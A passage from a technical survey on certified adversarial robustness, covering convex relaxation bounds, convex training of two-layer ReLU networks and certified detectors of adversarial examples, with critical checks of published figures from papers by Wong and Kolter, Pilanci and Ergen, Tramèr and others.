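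Later the same year, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reduced the computation needed for training by using random projections to estimate the terms that take longest to compute. Computation then grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically. With ten projections, one pass through the MNIST training set took less than a minute. An estimate is enough for training because the exact bound can be computed afterwards.

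### Training against the bound

On an ordinarily trained network, the bound certified none of the MNIST test digits at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter therefore train the network to do well at the worst point of the outer set. They can do this because the whole bound, including ℓ and u, is differentiable.

The table compares ordinary training with training against the bound. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the slope of the loss and steps back into the ball. Certified error is the share of test inputs without a certificate for the correct class, or 100% minus certified accuracy.

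| Data | ε | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, robust training | Error under attack, robust training | Certified error, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| Street-view house numbers | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

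The true worst-case error lies between the values in the last two columns. On the activity data, these differ by less than half a percentage point, so a better certifier could barely improve the result. The house-number figures are less certain because the paper reports a certified error of 42.09% in its text but 40.67% in its table.

Training tightens the bound mainly by making most units stay either on or off throughout the ball. In the trained digit network, few units have bounds that span zero, and 90% of third-layer units are off for every input in the ball. Training this way also wastes capacity, since some filters end up with all their weights at zero, and ordinary test error on clothing images more than doubles.

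### Flagging what cannot be certified

Certifying the network's own answer does not require the true label, so a system can attempt it whenever an input arrives. Under Wong and Kolter's detection rule, the system computes the network's answer, tries to certify it over the ε-ball around the received input, and flags the input if certification fails.

The rule flags every successful attack that changes the input by at most ε. Suppose the network gives the right answer on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x to x′, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the network gives a different answer. Then x lies in the ε-ball around x′, so the statement "no change of size at most ε alters the answer at x′" is false. A sound certifier never proves a false statement, so it fails at x′ and the rule flags the input.

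The proof requires only that the certifier be sound, so the same detector could use a Lipschitz bound. The guarantee covers any attack that stays within ε, including those not yet invented. The detector can miss larger changes, as well as clean inputs that the network already misclassifies, which an attacker could use unaltered. It may also miss an altered input if the network's answer stays the same, since it detects only successful evasion.

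The rule raises a false alarm on any clean input that is really within ε of a different answer, and on any for which the bound is too loose. In the table, 5.82% of the clean digit test images lack a certificate for the correct class, including the 1.80% that the network misclassifies. The remaining 4.02% are classified correctly but still flagged. The misclassified images may or may not be flagged, so the false-alarm rate is between 4.0% and 5.8%. For clothing, the same calculation gives a rate between 12.8% and 34.5%. On the ordinarily trained digit network, the rule would flag every digit that the network classifies correctly.

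In a malware scanner, the detector should check "harmless" answers, because a successful attack produces one. The feature-convex classifier certifies only "malware", so this detector cannot use its tangent bound, but an outer bound can certify either answer. Wong and Kolter tested only ℓ∞ balls, which are a poor model of byte replacement. A useful scanner would need the ℓ1 version of the bound, computed for inputs far larger than an image of a digit.

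### Cascades and the 3.1% figure

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reported a certified error of 3.1% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, down from 5.8%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, or two grey levels per value, it reported 36.4%, down from a previous best of 80%. Both new figures come from cascades and are not valid bounds.

A cascade is a sequence of networks, each trained on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. It returns the answer of the first network that can certify its own answer, and treats that answer as certified for the whole cascade. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate may be false. Suppose the first network cannot certify its answer at x, and the second certifies "3". At a nearby x′, the first network may certify "8". Both certificates are valid for the individual networks, but the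 cascade's answer changes from "3" at x to "8" at x′.

Mangal and colleagues designed an attack around this flaw and ran it on the published cascades. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.07% at ε = 0.1, but under attack it classified only 17.51% of the test digits correctly. Accuracy fell less on CIFAR-10, where a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 64.87% at ε = 2/255 still scored 58.15%. These results only partly support their conclusion that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best single network, because accuracy under attack fell below that network's certified accuracy in seven of fifteen cases, all on MNIST.

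They did not attack the cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because the released version contained only one network, but the flaw in the certificate still applies to the cascade. The 2018 paper's best results without cascades are certified errors of 3.67% on MNIST and 46.11% on CIFAR-10. The flaw also matters for a detector, because an unsound certifier would let attacks through unflagged.

### A semidefinite bound

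Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different relaxation at about the same time, for networks with one hidden layer. Let h(x) = v·σ(Wx) be the rival's lead over the correct class, where σ is the activation function. The attacker wants to make h positive. Moving by at most ε in each coordinate raises h by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient in the ball. The gradient depends on x only through the slopes of the activations, which lie between 0 and 1 for a ReLU. Allowing any combination s of such slopes gives

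$$h(x+\delta) \le h(x) + \varepsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\ t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \text{diag}(v)\, s$$

for m hidden units and d inputs. The vector t is there because the ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with any such t.

This maximum is still hard to compute, because it involves products of the unknowns s and t. Raghunathan and colleagues rescale s to lie between −1 and 1, collect a constant 1 and all the unknowns into a vector y, and write the problem in terms of the matrix yyᵀ, which contains the products of every pair of entries in y. They then let this matrix be replaced by any matrix P that is positive semidefinite, meaning that qᵀPq ≥ 0 for every vector q, and whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The set of such matrices includes every permitted yyᵀ, so the maximum over it is an upper bound on the original maximum, and because the set is convex, standard methods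 can find this bound.

The maximum does not depend on x, so it only has to be computed once for all inputs. It is in effect a Lipschitz constant for the ℓ∞ norm. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a certified error of 35% with a test error of 4.2%. The comparison with 5.8% overstates the advantage of the linear relaxation, because Wong and Kolter used a deeper convolutional network. Wong and Kolter report that on the smaller networks their method gave lower certified error but higher test error.

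### The relaxation barrier

In the one-input example, no choice of slope α gives a bound above 0.75, although the true minimum is 1.25. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. It applies to every method that relaxes each activation separately, given bounds on the activation's input. For ReLU networks, no such method can beat the optimum of the linear program with triangles. Working in the dual does not help, because even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimum.

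To test whether the limit matters in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the bounds on every hidden unit. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. The attack gives a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the last two columns give upper bounds. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, and a range means it ran out of time on some digits.

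| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, at most 34.37% of the digits are vulnerable or misclassified, but the best linear program fails to certify 61.59%. Since the clean error is 3.33%, a detector built on that program would flag at least 58% of clean digits. For the network trained against the dual bound, the barrier adds less than three percentage points to the share of digits left uncertified. Salman and colleagues accordingly note that the barrier need not stop anyone from training certifiable networks. It is a much greater obstacle to certifying a network that someone else trained for accuracy.

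### Ways past the barrier

One way past the barrier is to relax several units together. In the example, the linear program sets the two hidden outputs to 1 and 0 at x = 0.5, but the network's actual outputs satisfy z₁ − z₂ ≤ ½ for every x from −1 to 2. Adding this condition raises the program's minimum to 1.25, the exact answer. Multi-neuron relaxations use conditions of this kind. The difficulty is the number of possible groups, since a layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

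A single unit can also have a tighter relaxation than the triangle, which depends only on the range of ẑ and ignores the separate ranges of the values that make it up. For example, y + ReLU(x − y) equals the larger of x and y. If both lie between 0 and 1, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord allows ReLU(x − y) to reach ½ when x = y = 1, and the bound on the maximum is 1.5. But since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is also at most 1 − y, and adding y gives a bound of 1, the exact maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds verifiers on inequalities of this type. Its fast verifier outperformed the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows.

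Semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks are also not subject to the barrier, because they track products between different units, but they require a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses second-order cone programs, which are more general than linear programs but less general than semidefinite programs. Its networks are still small. The MNIST network trained for certification has 166,406 parameters, the same number as the small MNIST network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* eight years earlier.

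Branch and bound instead splits the problem into cases. In the example, it splits on the sign of x. If x is at most 0, both units are off and g is 1.75. If x is between 0 and 2, the first unit outputs x, so it needs no chord, and the minimum is 1.25. The exact minimum over both cases is therefore 1.25. Every further split can double the number of cases, but a case needs no more splitting once its relaxed bound is positive. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Pfrommer and colleagues compared with their convex classifier, works this way.

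Splitting works best when few units have bounds that span zero, and robust training produces such networks. The exact solver in the table also relies on splitting. It finished every digit for the network trained against the dual bound but ran out of time on the other two networks.

The min-max method that Anderson develops in his thesis avoids relaxation altogether by rewriting the network. The example becomes

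$$g(x) = \min\{\, \max(1.75,\ 0.75 + x),\ \ \max(1.75 - x,\ 0.75 + x) \,\}$$

Over the ball, the minima of the two inner functions are 1.75 and 1.25, and the smaller is exact.

The amount of computation depends on the size of this form, which can be enormous. If a network has one hidden layer of 50 units, with linearly independent incoming weights and non-zero outgoing ones, then every on/off pattern of the units occurs for some input, and each pattern gives the network a different slope. A min-max form equals one of its affine functions at every point, so it needs a separate affine function for each of the 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵ in total. A designer could instead train a min-max function directly and choose the number of pieces, but would then be working with an unfamiliar kind of model.

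### Certified training after 2018

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, give better results in training than tighter ones because they produce a better-behaved loss. The leading methods combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. One of them computes the bounds over only a small part of the ball, around an adversarial example. A branch-and-bound verifier supplies the certificates after training, so the bounds used in training no longer have to be tight enough to prove robustness.

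De Palma and colleagues also note that a wide gap often remains between the best certified accuracy and the best accuracy under known attacks. Part of the gap may come from real vulnerability that the attacks miss, and part comes from loose bounds from the verifiers or accuracy lost in making a network easy to verify.

The benchmarks have changed little. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests a seven-layer convolutional network at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that on MNIST at 0.3, plain interval training and two newer methods reach very similar combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy once each is properly tuned. It suggests that interval-based training has probably reached its limit on that benchmark and urges caution about reported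 advances. A small gain on MNIST at that radius may therefore come from tuning the new method more carefully than its rivals. The finding does not show whether the same is true of CIFAR-10, where certified errors have been far higher.

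## Training a two-layer network as a convex problem

The search for a network's weights can also be a convex problem. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that a finite convex program finds the weights with the lowest training loss for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

Such a network has m hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, \text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x)$$

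It is called two-layer because the output weights α count as the second layer. Given n training inputs x_k with targets y_k, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(f(x_k) - y_k\big)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\|u_j\|_2^2 + \alpha_j^2\big)$$

### From weights to activation patterns

One obstacle to convexity is the product of α and u. In the first section's example, the weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) fitted the same point exactly, but their average did not. Only the product affects the output, so a single vector v = αu can describe a unit with a positive output weight. For a given v, the unit's penalty is smallest when α and u have equal length, and it then equals β‖v‖₂.

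The other obstacle is that the ReLU switches each unit on or off. An activation pattern records whether a unit is on or off at each training point. Once the pattern is fixed, the unit contributes v·x_k where it is on and zero where it is off, so its contribution is linear in v. The vector v must also produce that pattern, which requires v·x_k ≥ 0 at the "on" points and v·x_k ≤ 0 at the "off" points. The vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone.

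Pilanci and Ergen list all P possible patterns. Pattern i gets a vector vᵢ for units with positive output weights and a vector wᵢ for units with negative ones. With d_ik equal to 1 if pattern i is on at point k and 0 otherwise, the program is

$$\min_{v,\,w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i} d_{ik}(v_i - w_i)\cdot x_k - y_k\Big)^2 + \beta\sum_{i}\big(\|v_i\|_2 + \|w_i\|_2\big)$$

$$\text{subject to } (2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i\cdot x_k \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ (2d_{ik}-1)\,w_i\cdot x_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i, k$$

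One vector per pattern and sign is enough, because if two units share both, the sum of their vectors lies in the same cone, gives the same predictions and has no larger a penalty. The penalty is a group norm, which tends to set whole vectors to zero, so the solution uses few patterns.

The program has the same minimum as the original training problem, provided the network has a hidden unit for every non-zero vector in the solution. The network needs at most n + 1 hidden units. Each non-zero vᵢ becomes a unit with hidden weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖₂ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖₂. Each non-zero wᵢ becomes a unit in the same way, but with a negative output weight. The result also holds for other convex losses.

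### Three training points

Take the inputs −1, 1 and 2 with targets −2, 1 and 2, and let β = 0.1. A unit with a positive hidden weight is on at 1 and 2, and one with a negative weight is on only at −1, so there are two patterns. At the optimum only v₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0 are non-zero, and the program reduces to

$$\min\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_1-1)^2 + (2v_1-2)^2 + (w_2+2)^2\big] + 0.1\,(v_1 + |w_2|)$$

The solution is v₁ = 0.98 and w₂ = −1.9, which gives the network

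$$f(x) = 0.98\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 1.9\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

No network of this form, with any number of units, has a lower penalised loss than this one. But its slope falls from 1.9 to 0.98 as x increases past zero, so it is not convex in its input, and the tangent bound of the feature-convex classifier does not apply to it.

Units usually also have an offset, which is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. The three points then have six possible patterns: all on, all off, the leftmost one or two on, and the rightmost one or two on. No unit can be on only at the middle point or only at the outer two.

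### Too many patterns to list

For n training points, Pilanci and Ergen give the bound

$$P \le 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

where r is the rank of the data matrix, the number of linearly independent directions among the training inputs. For 600 small images with 147 values each, this allows about 10¹⁴³ patterns. A standard solver needs time of order d³r³(n/r)³ʳ for inputs with d values.

The "polynomial-time" in the paper's subtitle therefore holds only for a fixed rank. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter has rank 9, but the time still grows as n²⁷. Pilanci and Ergen note that nobody can remove the exponential dependence on dimension unless P = NP, even for two hidden units.

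They suggest instead drawing random vectors u, recording the pattern each one produces, and solving the program for those patterns alone. This finds the best network that uses the sampled patterns, which may be worse than the best network overall. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a limited guarantee for this method. With 600 training points, about 24,000 sampled patterns are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that one more random pattern has at most a 5% chance of lowering the loss.

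The theorem does not bound how much further the loss could fall, and a pattern that random sampling almost never finds might lower it a great deal. Bai and colleagues concede that they have not directly bounded the gap to the exact optimum, so their description of the trained network as "nearly optimal" is too strong.

In their test on 40 random points in a plane, the loss barely improved beyond 128 patterns, which they compare with a theoretical maximum of 11,239. The bound above allows only 80 patterns for rank 2, or 1,562 with an offset, so their sample covered a much larger share of the possible patterns than 128 out of 11,239.

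### Adding the attacker

Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, extended the program to an attacker who can change each input value by at most ε. Such an attacker can lower v·x by up to ε‖v‖₁, so they tighten the constraints to

$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i \cdot x_k \ge \epsilon\|v_i\|_1$$

and do the same for wᵢ. No unit can then switch on or off anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball, or box, around a training point. Inside each box the network is linear, with slope s_k = Σᵢ d_ik(vᵢ − wᵢ), and the worst change has a simple formula. For labels y_k of +1 or −1, the hinge loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and grows linearly otherwise. Its largest value in the box is

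$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_k\, s_k\cdot x_k + \epsilon\|s_k\|_1\big)$$

This term is convex in the unknowns because s_k is linear in them. The program minimises the average of these terms plus the group penalty. Similar programs exist for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The minimum is the true worst-case loss of a real network, but only an upper bound on the best achievable adversarial training loss. The tighter constraints exclude every network with a unit that switches inside a training box, and one of those networks might do better. In the three-point example with ε = 1.2, the attacker can push the point at 1 past zero, where every unit without an offset switches, so only the zero network satisfies the constraints. Its loss is 4.5, while the excluded network 0.5 ReLU(x) has a worst-case loss of about 4.04, penalty included.

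The published procedure also samples patterns from randomly altered copies of the training data. This cannot help, because the constraints cover the case where the attacker changes nothing, so any non-zero vector must also produce its pattern on the original data.

### Birds against ships

Bai and colleagues tested the method on 600 CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and ships, shrunk to 147 values each. They set ε to 10, presumably grey levels out of 255, and sampled 36 patterns, so the networks had at most 72 hidden units. They trained the networks on a laptop with a general-purpose convex solver. The table gives averages over seven runs, and the attack is projected gradient descent with 40 steps.

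| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ordinary | 79.56% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
| Gradient descent, adversarial with a one-step attack | 75.30% | 60.99% | 0.837 |
| Gradient descent, adversarial with projected gradient descent | 76.56% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Convex, ordinary | 81.01% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Convex, adversarial | 78.36% | 66.81% | 0.651 |

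Convex adversarial training beat ordinary adversarial training on both clean and attacked pictures. Its objective was also lower, at 0.651 compared with 0.822. These figures may understate the gap, because 0.651 is an exact worst case, whereas 0.822 includes only the damage the attack found. On the same pictures, networks trained with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation scored 58.65% under attack, and those trained with the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues scored 40.45%.

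These are experimental results on a very small problem. The sampling theorem requires more patterns than training points, so it does not apply to a sample of 36.

In *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) reported a smaller advantage on a medical data set with 581 training cases and five features. At ε = 0.12, convex adversarial training scored 75.68% under attack, against 74.00% for ordinary adversarial training, and took 38 seconds instead of 143. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.00% against 81.35%. This time its objective was higher, at 0.966 against 0.696, probably because the constraints exclude some networks.

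### When a lower loss makes a worse network

In the table, the network trained with ordinary convex training fits the training images almost perfectly and has the best clean accuracy, but the attack fools it almost every time. The training loss does not include attacks, so solving the problem more exactly does not make the network more robust.

A lower loss can also hurt accuracy on clean inputs. Bai and colleagues trained networks on 11,809 images to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, with squared error as the loss and 24 sampled patterns. They compared the general solver with ADMM, a faster method that breaks the program into small subproblems and solves them in turn.

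| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 seconds |
| Convex, general solver | 1.1 | 70.99% | 4.1 hours |
| Convex, ten steps of ADMM | 223.2 | 98.90% | 13 minutes |

The general solver came closest to the optimum but produced by far the worst classifier, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ADMM would eventually reach the same optimum, but it did well because it was stopped long before then. The problem was much milder with cross-entropy loss, where the solver's network reached 98.21%.

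### Training boxes and new inputs

The program computes the exact worst case at every training point, but a point has a certificate only if its worst-case hinge loss is below 1. The "guaranteed adversarial robustness on training data" that Bai and colleagues claim therefore covers only the points with certificates. In a one-dimensional test with random labels, the program left a point without a certificate when its box conflicted with its neighbours'. In the bird and ship experiment, each picture without a certificate adds at least 1 to the sum averaged in the objective, so an objective of 0.651 guarantees certificates for only about 35% of the training pictures. The true share may be higher.

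The guarantee does not extend to new inputs, because the constraints apply only to the training boxes. The three-point network satisfies them at ε = 0.5. Suppose a scanner uses this network and flags any input scoring above −0.4. A new input at 0.2 scores about 0.20, and the attacker can move it as far as −0.3. If we assume, as the training formula does, that no unit switches inside the box, the slope stays at 0.98 and the score falls only to −0.29, which would falsely certify the input as robust. The units actually switch at zero and the score falls to −0.57, so the scanner does not flag the input.

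A valid certificate for a new input must allow for this switching, as the outer bounds in the previous section do. Networks with 72 hidden units are small enough that an exact verifier is worth trying. The bird and ship table gives accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

### Deeper networks

Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, derived convex programs for convolutional networks with two and three layers. Bai and colleagues show how to account for an attacker in a two-layer version by applying the robust constraints to each image patch. They also note that one can build a deep network by training one-hidden-layer networks in sequence, each on top of the last. Each stage can be a convex problem, but the best solution at each stage may not give the best deep network.

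*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of patterns by assuming that most weights are zero. For example, if each unit may use only two of the 147 values in the bird and ship pictures, there are 10,731 possible pairs, each with at most 1,200 patterns. The total is at most about 13 million patterns, compared with 10¹⁴³ without the assumption. Solving the program exactly then gives the best network whose units are this sparse, but a denser network may have a lower loss.

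### Starting from a trained network

Recent papers differ on how safe sampling is. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses sampled patterns and states that under mild conditions the sampled program keeps the original optimum. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, warn that training with a poor sample can do much worse than gradient descent. Their version of the equivalence requires the sample to contain every pattern that some optimal network uses. Nobody can check this without already knowing such a network, so the condition is hard to call mild in practice.

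The patterns therefore come from a network that gradient descent has already trained. The convex program then finds the best weights for those patterns. The original weights are among the candidates, so the result cannot be worse than the original network on the training objective. This guarantee is weaker than global optimality, but it does not depend on which patterns happen to be sampled. Earlier methods that reused a trained network's patterns doubled the number of hidden units, which made it hard to tell whether an improvement came from the optimisation or from the extra units.

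Yin and Lesage-Landry also add a penalty on ρ, where √ρ is an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. To keep the problem convex, they fix the sizes of the output weights and alternate between tightening the bound and improving the hidden weights. The objective never rises, but it may settle above the global minimum.

Unlike the robust constraints, this bound applies to new inputs. If the sign of f(x) gives the class, |f(x)|/√ρ is a certified radius. The steepest slope in the three-point network is 1.9, so an input at 1, with a score of 0.98, has a certified radius of 0.52, while its true distance to the boundary is 1.

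Their experiments used networks with 100 hidden units to predict quantities instead of classes. On four data sets, for at least one choice of starting network, the convex step gave the lowest median error across clean inputs and two strengths of attack. They measured errors under attack, not certified radii, so we don't know how large a certified radius this training could give a malware or spam detector.

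## Detectors with a proof that they catch bounded attacks

Detectors can fail even though noticing tampering looks easier than finding an input's correct label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they examined, many of them with attacks not tailored to the detector. The properties that supposedly distinguished adversarial examples from natural images were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. A proof that a detector catches every attack within a given bound avoids this problem, because it holds however the attacker finds the change.

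### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is not much easier than classification. A detector is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every input within ε of x, either rejects that input or labels it correctly. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

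The classifier first runs the detector on the received input x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

If x̂ is within ε/2 of x, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is in the ball and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepts inputs that close to x only when they are labelled correctly, so the classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

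The search may take far too long, since the set of accepted inputs can have any shape and the ball may have thousands of dimensions. But the construction uses no extra training data. Tramèr points to evidence that the amount of data limits robustness more than computation does, so a slow classifier more robust than every known one would be nearly as surprising as a fast one.

This gives a quick test for detection claims. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9, counting the rejection of an altered input as a success. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector was reported to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, much more than the average distance from a digit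 to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

The test does not prove that a claim is false, because nobody has ruled out that slow classifiers could be much more robust. It is also less informative for certified detectors, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. In principle, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input in the ball. Even so, the published figures fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures are 33% and 32%.

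### When half the radius is enough

The reduction also works in reverse, and the reason is a simple fact about certificates. Suppose x and x̂ have certified radii r and r̂ but different answers. The two balls cannot overlap, because the classifier would have to give both answers at any shared point. So

$$\|x - \hat x\| \ge r + \hat r$$

If a detector accepts only inputs with a certified radius above ε/2, any two accepted inputs with different answers are more than ε apart. An attacker who starts from an accepted input and changes it by at most ε therefore cannot change the answer without triggering the detector.

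Wong and Kolter's detection rule checks the full radius ε. Checking half of it causes fewer false alarms, but the guarantee no longer covers attacks that start from an input the detector would flag. Suppose a malware file lies very close to the boundary, so the detector flags it. A change of size ε could move the file almost ε into the harmless region, where it would pass the ε/2 check but not the full one. Malware authors can choose which files to disguise, so the full check seems safer for a scanner.

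### A detector built on a Lipschitz bound

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certified detector as one that has the full guarantee for ℓ2 changes of at most ε. A detector that flags every input satisfies this definition, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

Let f have Lipschitz constant L, and let q be the margin. If the classifier puts x in class a and x̂ in class b, then

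$$\begin{aligned} q(x) + q(\hat x) &\le \big(f_a(x) - f_b(x)\big) + \big(f_b(\hat x) - f_a(\hat x)\big) \\ &\le \sqrt{2}\,\|f(x) - f(\hat x)\|_2 \\ &\le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x - \hat x\|_2 \end{aligned}$$

The first step holds because a margin is the lead over the closest rival class, so the lead over any other class is at least as large. Dividing by √2L gives the two-ball inequality again, with the Lipschitz radii in place of r and r̂. Since q(x) is never negative, every successful attack of size ε or less has a margin of at most √2Lε. A detector that flags every input with a margin in this range is therefore certified.

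Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The detector caught every successful attack. Its false-alarm rate rose from 10.5% at ε = 0.1 to 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1. Their discussion gives 35–41% for the certified detector at ε = 0.5, but in their table those figures belong to two uncertified versions.

At ε = 0.5, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 58.5% for the new detector and 86% for the baseline from earlier work. This gap is puzzling because both detectors use the same rule. The baseline flags any input whose certified radius on SortNet is below ε, and by the Lipschitz formula that radius is q/(√2L), as in the new detector. The same rule on the same network cannot produce both rates, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps a different formula for the radius.

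### An estimate in place of the bound

For an ordinary network there is usually no useful bound on L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from the received input z. The detector takes up to ten gradient steps away from z, staying within ε of it, and stops as soon as the label changes. Let z′ be the point it reaches and q(z′) the lead that z's label still has there, which is negative if another label has overtaken it. The estimate is

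$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}$$

The published formula divides by the larger of ε and the distance from z to z′, but the search never leaves the ball, so the larger is always ε. With z′ standing in for the unknown clean input, the detector flags z if

$$q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\varepsilon = q(z) - q(z')$$

which simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out. In effect, the detector attacks the input it receives and flags it if the attack changes the label.

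This test is sensible because the clean original of a successful adversarial example z is within ε of z and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a point with a different label. But a ten-step search can miss such a point, so its failure does not prove that no such point exists. The detector accepts the input when the search fails, whereas the rule of Wong and Kolter flags any input it cannot certify.

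A second version also moves z to a nearby point with a larger margin (the paper's "local centroid") and estimates L from that point and z′. Given the same z′, it flags everything the first version flags and possibly more.

The paper counts a detection by the first version as certified if L′ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{q(x) + q(\hat x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|x - \hat x\|_2}$$

which is the smallest constant consistent with the inequality for x and x̂. That L′ reaches this value is an assumption, and the detector does not prove it. Nor can an operator check it, because L* depends on the clean input x, which only the attacker has. Researchers can check it in tests, where they made the attacks themselves.

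The condition also adds less than it appears to. For an attack of size exactly ε, it is equivalent to −q(z′) ≥ q(x), and for smaller attacks it is stricter. It can therefore hold only when the search has found a point that has a different label or where the two labels tie, and in that case the detector has already flagged the input. The same is true of the second version, whose condition requires such a point. The "certified" share in the experiments measures how far the search got on a particular set of attacks and is not a guarantee about other attacks.

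### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives results for the second version against a standard iterative attack. Detection is the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged. The last column is the share of successful attacks that were flagged and also met the condition on L′.

| Data | Network | ε | Detected | False alarms | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 1.0 | 100% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
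| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 32.8% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 72.3% |

The false alarms occur largely because the network is fragile. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, the standard attack changed the network's answer on 78.5% of pictures and a stronger one changed it on 98.5%, so a detector that looks for nearby label changes has to flag most clean pictures. Adversarial training makes such changes harder to find, and it cut the false alarm rate at this distance from 93.6% to 32.2%. The ℓ∞ version did worse, flagging 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures at two grey levels per value.

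The detector needs no retraining and is fairly fast. On ImageNet, the first version took 0.19 seconds per image and the second took 0.42, compared with 3.76 for a detector based on randomised smoothing.

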